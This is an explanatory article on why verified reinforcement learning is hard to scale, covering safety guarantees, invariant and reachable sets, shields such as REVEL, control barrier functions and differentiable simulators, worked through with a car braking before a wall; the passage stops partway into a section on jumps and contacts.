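# Why verified reinforcement learning is hard to scale: the need for known and differentiable dynamics, and the alternatives

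## What does it mean to verify a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to maximize the total reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists games, robotics, data-centre cooling, finance and the fine-tuning of language models among the uses of reinforcement learning.

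The environment also follows a rule, called its dynamics, which gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write this as x′ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u the action, w random noise and x′ the state one step later. An agent can learn without anyone writing f down, because it only has to act and observe what happens. That is much of the appeal of reinforcement learning, but not knowing f also makes the agent harder to verify.

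To verify an agent is to prove mathematically that it will meet a stated safety requirement. Unlike testing, a proof also covers runs that nobody tried. Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that such guarantees depend on how a neural network interacts with its surroundings, not on the network alone. For example, a policy that brakes hard 45 metres before a wall may stop in time on dry asphalt but hit the wall on ice, even though the network's weights are the same. Any proof therefore needs some statement about the dynamics, and how strong that statement has to be affects how well verification scales.

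### A car and a wall

One example is a car driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance d to the wall and its speed v. Its action is how hard to accelerate or brake, up to a maximum braking rate b, and it might earn reward for getting close to the wall quickly.

The specification is an exact statement of what counts as safe, usually given as a set of forbidden states. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) encodes it as a function h, where a state s is safe if h(s) ≤ 0 and unsafe if h(s) > 0. For the car, h can be −d, which makes every state with a negative distance forbidden, because the car would be inside the wall.

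Avoiding forbidden states one step at a time is not enough, because an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s. If its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², it will hit the wall at 10 m/s or more, whatever the policy does.

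*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for a theorem prover, derives the stopping distance of a car approaching a stop sign. If the car starts at speed v and full braking slows it at rate b, its speed after t seconds is v − bt, which reaches zero at t = v/b. By then it has covered vt − bt²/2, which equals v²/(2b). The car is therefore safe exactly when v²/(2b) is at most d, its distance from the sign. With b = 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop, while one at 40 m/s needs 160 metres.

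### Three different promises

People who call an agent "safe" may be promising quite different things.

The weakest guarantee covers only average behavior. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c_h to each step h of the ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the policy must maximize reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit ξ.

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ξ

Here E is the average over all possible runs, and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that shrinks later costs. Wachi and colleagues say this formulation is popular because it is convenient. The cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two using a weight and otherwise work much as before.

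Suppose a crash counts as 1 and ends the trip, and the expected total per trip must not exceed 0.01. Without discounting, a policy can meet this limit while crashing on one trip in a hundred. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as only about 0.0066, so a policy that crashes on every trip also meets the limit if each crash happens at step 500 or later.

Wachi and colleagues show that, without discounting, the probability of ever entering a forbidden state is at most the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states, so a tight limit on that average does bound the risk. But *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) reports that methods built on expected cost often struggle to enforce a bound on the probability of reaching unsafe states, because they constrain it only indirectly. Stating a limit also doesn't prove that an algorithm respects it. The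 survey's table lists no theoretical safety guarantee for several of the best-known algorithms for this problem, including constrained policy optimization.

A stronger promise is safety with a stated probability. Ma and colleagues require that

Pr[the state is safe at every step from 0 to K] ≥ 1 − ζ

where K is the number of steps and ζ the tolerated chance of failure. It matters a great deal that this covers the whole run. Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic level of safety for each constraint at each time step, and such a figure can look better than it is. If every step is safe with probability 99.9% and failures are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of ending without one.

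The strongest guarantee is safety in every case the model allows. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) requires the state to be safe at every step, indefinitely, from every starting state in a given set. A single failure violates this requirement, however safe the agent is on average. The guarantee still depends on the model. If the model assumes a car can brake at 5 m/s² and the real car manages only 4, the proof does not apply to the real car.

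Researchers call these soft, probabilistic and hard safety. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a mobile robot, for which a soft constraint limits the number of crashes per run and a hard constraint requires that the robot never crash into a pedestrian. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard safety suits cases where a single violation is catastrophic, but it requires an accurate model and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Wachi and colleagues also note that stricter constraints usually mean less reward.

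### Safe after training, or during it as well

A learning agent starts untrained and explores, often by trying random actions. An agent that never hits a wall after training may therefore have hit one thousands of times during training. These crashes do no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot each one means repairs or worse.

A safety guarantee therefore needs to specify when it applies. Wachi and colleagues mark whether each algorithm's guarantee holds during training, only after learning has converged, or not at all. Training on a fixed set of past recordings is trivially safe because the agent never acts in the real environment while it learns, though it may misbehave afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sets the strictest standard. It reserves "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees in both training and operation, and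 its survey excludes work that only verifies a finished policy. That seems too narrow here, because a proof about a finished policy is useful when the training took place in simulation. But such a proof does not cover safety during training, and papers in this field do not always use the terms the same way.

### Two routes to a proof

An invariant set is a set of safe states that the agent, once inside, can always stay in by choosing suitable actions. Proofs that use an invariant set work by induction, and Quesel and colleagues list three things to check: the starting states lie in the set, the set contains no forbidden state, and every step that begins in the set ends in it.

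For the car, the set is all states with v²/(2b) ≤ d. It contains no forbidden state, because d ≥ v²/(2b) ≥ 0. Full braking keeps the car in the set, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance both shrink at rate v, so the margin between them stays constant until the car stops.

Accelerating eats into that margin, so the policy may do it only when enough is left. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, work this out for a train that must stop before a given point and whose controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. In the car's terms, it may accelerate at rate A only if

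vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ d

The first two terms are the distance the car covers while speeding up, and the last is the stopping distance from the higher speed. With T = 0.5 s and A = 2 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres to speed up safely. Between 40 and 54.35 metres from the wall, it is still safe but may no longer speed up.

Such a proof holds for any number of steps because it works by induction. *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, the documentation of a software toolbox, states that a controller can guarantee its constraints for all time if and only if the state lies in a controlled invariant set. The set only establishes that suitable actions exist, so the policy must still be made to take them, for instance with a shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. For systems more complex than the car, finding the set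 is the hard part, and control barrier functions are one popular way to describe it.

The other route uses the reachable set, which is all the states the system can be in after a given number of steps. The verifier takes the set of starting states, applies the dynamics with every possible action and disturbance to get the set one step later, and repeats. Suppose the car starts 52 to 54 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, braking fully, and its brakes slow it at 4 to 5 m/s².

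| Time | Distance to the wall | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 52 to 54 m | 20 m/s |
| 1 s | 34 to 36.5 m | 15 to 16 m/s |
| 2 s | 20 to 24 m | 10 to 12 m/s |
| 3 s | 10 to 16.5 m | 5 to 8 m/s |
| 4 s | 4 to 14 m | 0 to 4 m/s |
| 5 s | 2 to 14 m | 0 m/s |

The distance never falls below 2 metres, so the car is safe for these five seconds, which make up the verified horizon.

Exact reachable sets usually take too much computation to find, as *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) notes, so verifiers compute larger sets that are sure to contain them. If the larger set misses the forbidden states, the true one does too. If the larger set includes a forbidden state, the system may still be safe, and *Power System CBFs* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own certificate. If the verifier had rounded each distance range outward by half a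 metre per step, the lower end after five steps would be −0.5 metres, and the proof would fail even though the car is safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the same kind of false alarm and reduces it by recomputing the sets more finely for as long as time permits.

The errors also accumulate. Mitsch puts the practical limit for learned controllers at seconds, too short to cover a flight of several hours. This limit can be avoided when the last reachable set lies inside an invariant set, which Krasowski and colleagues count among the standard ways to verify an action. The car meets this condition because it is standing still after five seconds, and it remains safe as long as it stays still with its brakes on.

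### How much must the engineer know?

Both proofs used a formula for how the car moves. For Brunke and colleagues this is no accident of the example: the ability to guarantee safety inevitably depends on how much the engineer knows beforehand. A method may start from any of these, from the most knowledge to the least:

- Exact equations. The engineer can write down how d and v change, and b is 5, not roughly 5.
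- Differentiable equations. There is a formula or program whose output changes smoothly with state and action, even if some of its coefficients are a bit off. Its derivatives tell how much small changes matter: at 20 m/s, one more metre per second adds about 4 metres to the stopping distance.
- Worst-case bounds. The brakes deliver somewhere between 4 and 5 m/s², and nobody knows where. The proof has to assume 4, so the car needs 50 metres instead of 40.
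- A simulator that the engineer can run but not look inside. Any state and action can go in, and only the outcome comes out.
- Recorded data. There is a log of past drives and no way to try anything new. If every drive took place on a dry road, the log holds nothing about rain.

Differentiability doesn't fit neatly into the order because it is a separate property. Exact equations can lack it, as when the car's speed jumps at the moment of impact, and an approximate model can have it.

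Hard guarantees stop being available partway down the list. Krasowski and colleagues allow a model much simpler than the real system, provided it covers everything relevant to safety that the system could do. Where no such model exists, they write, provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable. With only a simulator, the guarantee has to be weaker. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows, with a stated confidence, that a stated fraction of the states in the set, rather than all of them, have an action that keeps the system inside. This is still a real guarantee, but the induction can fail at the remaining states, which for the car could be the ones nearest the wall. Other methods learn from recordings alone, and *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) reviews several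 that learn safety functions this way. The list ends with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), which compares methods by the knowledge they require and the guarantees that result, lists the guarantees for this one as "none intrinsic".

Some guarantees are possible even when the dynamics are unknown. Ma and colleagues assume nothing about the form of the dynamics. They fit a model to data, put statistical bounds on its errors and compute reachable sets from the result, which gives them a probabilistic guarantee over a limited number of steps. Yun and colleagues prove safety for every step and every permitted starting state, but they need known, deterministic dynamics, and their largest test system, a quadrotor drone, has only ten state variables, compared with two for the car. The guarantee an engineer can give depends on how much is known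 about the dynamics and how large the system is.

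## How do shields use an explicit model of the environment?

If a shield checks every action the car's neural network proposes, nobody has to verify the network itself. As long as the check is correct, the car won't hit the wall, even if the network is untrained or exploring at random. The proof is much easier to produce because it covers only the shield and the dynamics.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning. Its shield follows steps that many later shields share. Before learning starts, an algorithm or an engineer uses the model to compute a safe region, usually an invariant set. During learning, the shield checks whether each proposed action keeps the system in that region and replaces any action that doesn't with one that does.

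### The test on the car

Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s, its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², and the policy picks a new action every half second. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so it is inside the safe region, v²/(2b) ≤ d, with 5 metres to spare.

The policy proposes to coast. In half a second the car would cover 10 metres and have 35 metres left, still moving at 20 m/s. It would need 40 metres to stop from that speed, so the shield rejects the action. Full braking would slow the car to 17.5 m/s over the same half second and leave 35.6 metres. The car would then need 30.6 metres to stop, so the shield brakes instead.

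Every stage used the model. The formula for the region follows from the car's equations of motion and b = 5. The same equations predict that coasting leads to 35 metres and braking to 35.6. The proof that full braking keeps the car in the region also depends on them. Without that proof, the shield might reject coasting and have no safe alternative. The test needed no derivatives, though, because the shield only put numbers into the model and compared the results.

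### From finite games to differential equations

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the safe region from a specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that has to allow everything the real environment can do.

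The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. In the model, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. An algorithm turns the model and the specification into a game in which the shield picks actions and the environment can respond in any way the model permits. The standard way to solve such a game is to start with all permitted states, delete those from which the environment can force a violation whatever the shield does, and repeat until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form the safe region.

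The tank's game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in. Shields for two grid worlds and a simulated car circling a block took at most two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

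A shield can also be much simpler than the task. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine using only screen images, while the shield needs just the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. It gets these from the simulator's internal state, which isn't available on a real submarine. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a shield can judge safety only if it observes the state correctly within known noise bounds, so a provably safe autonomous system would also need verified perception.

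The guarantee no longer holds if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, because the construction counts every such run as a win for the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. They also argue that this need is unavoidable, because if the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, the shield must have some information about which ones they are.

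A finite list of states suits a grid world better than a car, whose position and speed vary continuously. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer used the theorem prover KeYmaera X instead of a game. The engineer writes a hybrid program, which combines the controller's discrete choices, such as braking or accelerating, with differential equations for the motion in between, and then proves that the system stays safe however often this cycle of choice and motion repeats.

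Software derives two runtime checks from the verified model. The controller monitor tests whether the verified controller could have chosen a given action, and the model monitor tests whether the last observed step fits the model's equations. As long as the observed steps fit, the agent chooses only among verified actions. If a step doesn't fit, the agent may try any action, because the model is no longer a reliable basis for judging which actions are safe. Fulton and Platzer call this justified speculative control. Their theorem guarantees safe exploration only where the model describes the environment accurately.

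They tested the method on a simple model of cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the shielded policy from 12,848 starting states. It never crashed, as the proof guaranteed, while a policy from ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm, crashed from 10,492 of those states. But the shielded policy lost track of the lead car from 12,375 starting states and drove well from only 473, compared with 72 for ordinary Q-learning.

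Fulton and Platzer then made the simulation depart from the model by shifting the gap between the cars by two units with a probability of 5%. The shielded policies now crashed from between three and seven starting states, and from 41 when the probability was 50%. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a 2019 follow-up allows several candidate models, at least one of which must be correct at all times.

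### Replacing, projecting and masking

Krasowski and colleagues classify shields by how they handle unsafe actions. Action replacement replaces an unsafe action with a fixed fallback or a random safe action. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

For the car at 45 metres, the safe actions are those that brake at about 2.4 m/s² or harder. If the policy selects coasting, a replacement shield with full braking as its fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and a projection shield brakes at about 2.4 m/s². A masking shield would have limited the policy to braking between about 2.4 and 5 m/s² before it selected an action.

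Projection changes the agent's choice least, but half a second later the car needs all of its remaining 35.3 metres to stop, so full braking is the only safe action. Krasowski and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that projecting an action to the border of the safe set often left very few safe actions for the next step. Small numerical errors also made some projection problems unsolvable.

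Masking requires the whole set of safe actions at every step, which is easy to find when the agent has three actions but hard when actions are continuous. The survey proposes a continuous version, but it requires the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. The car at 45 metres doesn't meet this condition, because its safe actions all lie at the braking end.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms. Every shielded agent stayed safe, while unshielded agents still broke the constraints after training converged. On the quadrotor, the harder of the two tasks, replacement had the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened improved results further. The pendulum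 has only two state variables and the quadrotor six, so the ranking may not hold for larger systems.

The approaches also require different things from the model. Replacement requires a yes-or-no test and one safe action. Projection requires solving an optimization problem at each step, and one of its most common forms uses a control barrier function, whose condition contains a gradient.

### REVEL

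A shield that stays fixed during training can limit the agent, because engineers tend to build it cautiously and it doesn't reflect what the agent has learned. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with REVEL, a system that improves the shield along with the network.

REVEL starts from a worst-case model, P#. Given a state and an action, P# returns a set that must contain every possible next state. Suppose the car is 55 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and its brakes slow it by between 4 and 5 m/s². For half a second of full braking, P# returns distances from 45.5 to 45.6 metres and speeds from 17.5 to 18 m/s.

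The second ingredient is an inductive invariant φ, a set of states paired with a fallback policy g. If the system starts in φ, following g keeps it there, even in the worst case that P# allows. For the car, g can be full braking and φ the set of states with v²/8 ≤ d, a bound that assumes the weakest brakes.

REVEL's policy h combines the fallback g with a neural network f:

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise

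The agent takes the network's action if every possible outcome lies in φ, and otherwise uses the fallback g. If the network proposes full braking at 55 metres, the worst outcome is that the car is 45.5 metres away at 18 m/s. It needs 40.5 metres to stop from that speed, so the action is allowed. If the network proposes coasting, the car would end up 45 metres away and need 50 to stop, so g brakes instead. The safety of h depends only on g, φ and P#, so training can change the network in any way without invalidating the proof.

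The fallback is deliberately simple. It is piecewise linear, which means that flat boundaries divide the state space into regions and a linear formula gives the action in each. An engineer supplies the first g and its φ, and REVEL then repeats three steps.

1. Lift. A neural network learns to imitate g and becomes the new f.
2. Update. Ordinary gradient-based training improves f, while g and φ stay as they are. The network learns nothing from steps on which g takes over, so the more often that happens, the less accurate the training signal becomes.
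3. Project. REVEL searches for a new piecewise-linear g that behaves as much like the improved h as possible. It splits a region in two and fits a linear formula in each half. After every adjustment, it moves the formula's coefficients back into a range that the verifier has already proved safe. It then computes a new φ to match.

REVEL never has to verify a neural network, which would have been impractical in 2020. Anderson and colleagues report that the best verifiers of the time failed to verify any network from their benchmarks within half an hour, and a learning loop would need to repeat that check many times.

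REVEL was tested on ten small control tasks. For each one, the worst-case model was written by hand from the physics, as a set of piecewise-linear bounds. Where the true equations contain a sine, for instance, the model has one linear function above it and another below, and allows any value in between. The paper describes these approximations as necessary to make verification feasible.

The REVEL paper compares its method with two that offer no worst-case guarantee: DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, trained here with a penalty for safety violations, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost.

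| Task | Share of REVEL's training time spent on shield synthesis | Violations per run, DDPG | Violations per run, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 73.7% | 0 | 3.6 |
| Road | 90.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Road in two dimensions | 95.1% | 113.4 | 70.8 |
| Noisy road | 93.0% | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Noisy road in two dimensions | 96.5% | 107.4 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside the path | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Obstacle in the path | 83.2% | 96 | 118.6 |
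| Pendulum | 8.0% | 92.4 | 9,906 |
| Cruise control | 4.9% | 4 | 673 |
| Car racing | 78.5% | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |

DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rules on eight of the ten tasks, even though Anderson and colleagues lowered CPO's tolerance for violations from 25 to 1. REVEL is proven not to break these rules during training, but in these experiments the proof covers only a fixed number of steps from any state in φ.

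On eight of the tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time synthesizing shields. On the noisy road in two dimensions, for example, it spent about seven hours computing five new shields and 16 minutes training the network. The other two tasks, pendulum and cruise control, have simple safety rules, and their shields took under two minutes to compute.

REVEL, which updates its shield during training, outperformed a version with a fixed shield on four of the ten tasks, by a wide margin on the mountain car and the noisy road. It did not do so on the other six, where the hours of synthesis are hard to justify. Enforcing safety did little harm to performance, since REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks.

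This design does not limit the size of the network, but the worst-case model must stay small because an engineer has to write it and a verifier has to analyse it many times. Anderson and colleagues list the fixed model as a limitation and suggest updating it during learning.

### Shields in 2025 and 2026

In discrete worlds, shields still mostly start from a complete model. For grid worlds, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides software that generates this model and computes the risk of every action in every state. In one test, agents had to cross slippery ground next to lava. Agents with shields set to risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% had only a few accidents, while the unshielded agent kept having them throughout training. Real environments rarely come with rules from which software can generate a model. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*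 (2025) leaves the extension to highly dynamic, continuous environments to future work and says that shielding real autonomous systems depends on it.

Several agents pose a further problem, because whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do. Suppose two cars reach a crossing, and either may go but not both. If each car's shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other car does, neither car ever moves. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts. One car's shield commits that car to waiting, so the other car's shield can let the other car go. An algorithm checks all the commitments together before learning starts, and during training the agents try different verified contracts to see which earns the most reward.

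Adalat and colleagues tested this on six cooperative tasks. On three of them, no separate shields could enforce the safety rule without contracts. The agents can act without a central controller, but the method requires a finite model of the environment that captures everything relevant to safety, including the effects of every combination of the agents' actions.

Other recent work tries to use less prior knowledge. Feng and colleagues keep the theorem prover but leave some quantities in the equations unknown. In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is a linear function of the commanded one, with unknown coefficients. An expert proves safety once for any bounds on these coefficients. As the train runs, the shield uses noisy measurements to tighten the bounds, which lets it permit more actions. In another example, the track's slope is unknown, and the shield needs a limit on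 how quickly the slope's effect can change along the track. The guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements are noisy, and an expert still has to supply the form of the equations.

Existing shields typically assume that the safety-relevant dynamics are known, an assumption that *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as "seldom met in practice". The paper's method estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and permits exactly those policies that meet the safety requirement under the worst probabilities in these ranges. If the samples are representative, then with high confidence the true probabilities lie in the ranges and the guarantee carries over to the real environment.

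Continuous systems need stronger assumptions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds its safe region from data and handles continuous states by rounding them to a grid. It assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in a set of known features. It also must be given an initial safe region, along with actions that keep the system inside it with probability at least 1 − ε at each step.

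*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error estimate to each prediction. The paper uses this model to prove that the agent stays safe with high probability during learning and afterwards, and tests the method on a suite of continuous control tasks. Feng and colleagues had criticized earlier methods of this kind because their guarantees rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. This objection is serious because an error estimate only helps if the real dynamics are as smooth as the model assumes.

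*ProSh* (2025) goes furthest by using no model of the dynamics. Its shield relies on a backup critic, a learned function that estimates future risk, and its formal guarantee depends only on how accurate that critic is. The theory covers deterministic environments. The critic can be badly wrong early in training, when it has seen little data. As future work, the paper suggests a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy.

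## Why do many methods need differentiable dynamics?

The shield that rejected coasting at 45 metres needed no derivatives, but many other methods need them. Some safety proofs rest on a condition that contains derivatives, and if those derivatives are wrong, the proof is invalid. Other methods use derivatives only for training, to pass a learning signal back through a shield or a simulator. Wrong derivatives then make the policy learn slowly or badly, but a shield with a valid proof still keeps it safe.

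### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is zero or more on an invariant set and negative outside it. The system is safe as long as h never drops below zero. For the car, one such function is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, write the dynamics as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes by itself and g how the action u affects it. The chain rule then gives the rate at which h changes:

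dh/dt = ∇h·(f + gu)

Here ∇h, the gradient, lists the derivatives of h with respect to each state variable. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a set of this kind is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at the edge, where h = 0. But this rule puts no limit on what happens inside the set, so a policy could race towards the edge and need an abrupt correction there. The control barrier condition applies everywhere in the set:

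∇h·(f + gu) + α(h) ≥ 0

The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0, so it lets h fall quickly when the margin is large and more slowly as the margin shrinks. If α(h) = ch for some constant c, then h can shrink no faster than e^(−ct), which never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues state the general theorem that if the gradient of h isn't zero at the edge of the set, any policy that meets the condition and whose actions don't jump between neighbouring states keeps the system in the set.

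For the car, u is the acceleration. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed grows at rate u, so f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1). The gradient of h is (1, −v/b), and the condition becomes

−v − vu/b + α(h) ≥ 0

At 20 m/s and 45 metres from the wall, with b = 5 m/s², h = 45 − 40 = 5. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes −20 − 4u + 2.5 ≥ 0, so u ≤ −4.375, which means the car must brake at 4.375 m/s² or harder. At 40 metres it must brake fully, and at 80 metres or more it may coast. Full braking always meets the condition, because the first two terms then cancel.

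The half-second shield accepted braking at only 2.4 m/s² from the same position. The difference comes mostly from the choice of α. With α(h) = 2h, the barrier condition requires only 2.5 m/s², but braking must be harder later.

The derivative makes the condition linear in u, so a shield can find the closest permitted action by solving a quadratic program, an optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates this on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping with actuator limits.

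The theorem requires h to be differentiable, while f and g can have kinks but not jumps. For example, it covers a brake whose force rises with pedal pressure and then levels off, but not a car whose speed drops to zero the instant it hits a wall.

For many safety requirements, the first derivative of h doesn't contain the action. If the engineer chooses h = d for the car, for example, then dh/dt = −v, so the condition doesn't determine how hard the car must brake. Ames and colleagues keep differentiating until the action appears, which for the car happens at the second derivative, −u. Requirements on a robot's position usually need these extra derivatives. Each one involves a derivative of f, so the dynamics themselves must be differentiable. Barrier functions built from backup rollouts, which simulate a fallback controller from the current state, also need derivatives of the dynamics.

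### Learning through a shield

When a shield corrects an action, the reward depends on the corrected action, but training has to adjust the network that proposed the original one. Many algorithms treat the shield as part of the environment and learn from the observed outcomes, which requires no derivatives of the shield. Others use the chain rule, multiplying the derivative of the reward with respect to the corrected action by the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposed one.

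Yun and colleagues train their policy this way, through a layer that projects each proposed action onto the actions that their barrier conditions permit. Software can differentiate this projection without backpropagating through every step of the solver.

However, the derivative through a projection can be zero. At 45 metres, with α(h) = 0.5h, projection turns every proposal above −4.375 m/s² into exactly −4.375. Coasting and gentle braking lead to the same corrected action, so the gradient does not push the network's output towards either. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) prove that, for the shape of safe set they use, projection loses at least one direction of the gradient whenever it corrects an action. With a single action variable, as in the car, the whole gradient is lost.

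The ray mask is an alternative that squeezes the full range of actions towards the centre of the safe range. Suppose the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², so that its possible actions run from −5 to 2 and its safe ones from −5 to −4.375. The mask turns coasting into braking at about 4.47 m/s², and a slightly different proposed action now gives a slightly different corrected action. But the gradient shrinks to about a twentieth of its size, and the mask also changes actions that were already safe.

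Walter and colleagues try several fixes. One adds a penalty for the distance between the proposed and corrected actions, which pushes the network towards safe proposals. Another uses a curved mapping that changes safe actions less. A third computes the gradient as if the shield had not changed the action. That gradient can be misleading when the most rewarding action is unsafe, but the car still executes only safe actions.

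### Learning through a simulator

Ordinary reinforcement learning varies the agent's actions at random and uses the resulting rewards to estimate how to adjust the policy. This is a zeroth-order gradient estimate. A differentiable simulator also supplies the derivatives of each simulated step, and the chain rule combines them into a first-order, or analytic, gradient. For a car braking steadily from 20 m/s at 5 m/s², a single calculation shows that braking 0.1 m/s² harder shortens the stopping distance by about 0.8 metres, while a sampling method has to estimate this effect by comparing noisy runs.

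*Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo's MJX version, DiffTaichi and Nvidia's Warp/Newton among current simulators that provide derivatives. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses such simulators for goals written in temporal logic. Some methods also differentiate through a verifier, so that training makes the policy easier to verify.

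Walter and colleagues say they were the first to combine a differentiable simulator with a provably safe shield. Like REVEL's, the shield requires every possible next state to be safe. Their learning algorithm, short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), follows gradients through a limited number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. They compared it with two standard sampling-based algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), in ten runs per setting. The tasks were balancing a pendulum (two state variables), balancing a quadrotor (six), and running a house's battery and heat pump (three).

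The table gives the average total reward of the final policies, using the basic shields without repairs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Shield | SHAC | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Projection | −8 | −1,083 | −10 |
| Pendulum | Ray mask | −8 | −424 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | Projection | −333 | −338 | −402 |
| Quadrotor | Ray mask | −251 | −377 | −379 |
| House energy | Projection | −89,167 | −150,179 | −2,293 |
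| House energy | Ray mask | −8,793 | −1,843 | −339,006 |

With projection, two of SHAC's ten runs on the pendulum and three of PPO's on house energy never converged, and these averages exclude them.

Analytic gradients had a clear advantage on the quadrotor with the ray mask. With projection, SHAC and SAC reached about the same final performance, but SHAC needed less than half the steps. On the house energy task, a sampling-based algorithm had the best result with either shield. Walter and colleagues suspect that noise in this task degraded the analytic gradients.

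The basic shields also lowered SHAC's score on the quadrotor, which was −157 without any shield. Adding the penalty for corrections brought projection back to about the level of unshielded training. On the pendulum, projection increased the computation time of SHAC's training about fivefold, and the ray mask about tenfold. Learning from fewer steps therefore saves time only if each step is slow to simulate.

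The method assumes continuous actions, a smooth reward, safe sets of a convenient shape and a model that tightly bounds every possible next state. None of the three tasks involves hard contact between objects, where analytic gradients work least well.

### Jumps and contacts

Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and brakes at a constant rate. It loses one point of reward for each metre between it and the wall when it stops, or 100 points if it crashes. The lowest braking rate that avoids a crash is 4.44 m/s². The policy chooses the rate randomly, with a mean of 4.5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², so the car crashes in about 29% of runs.

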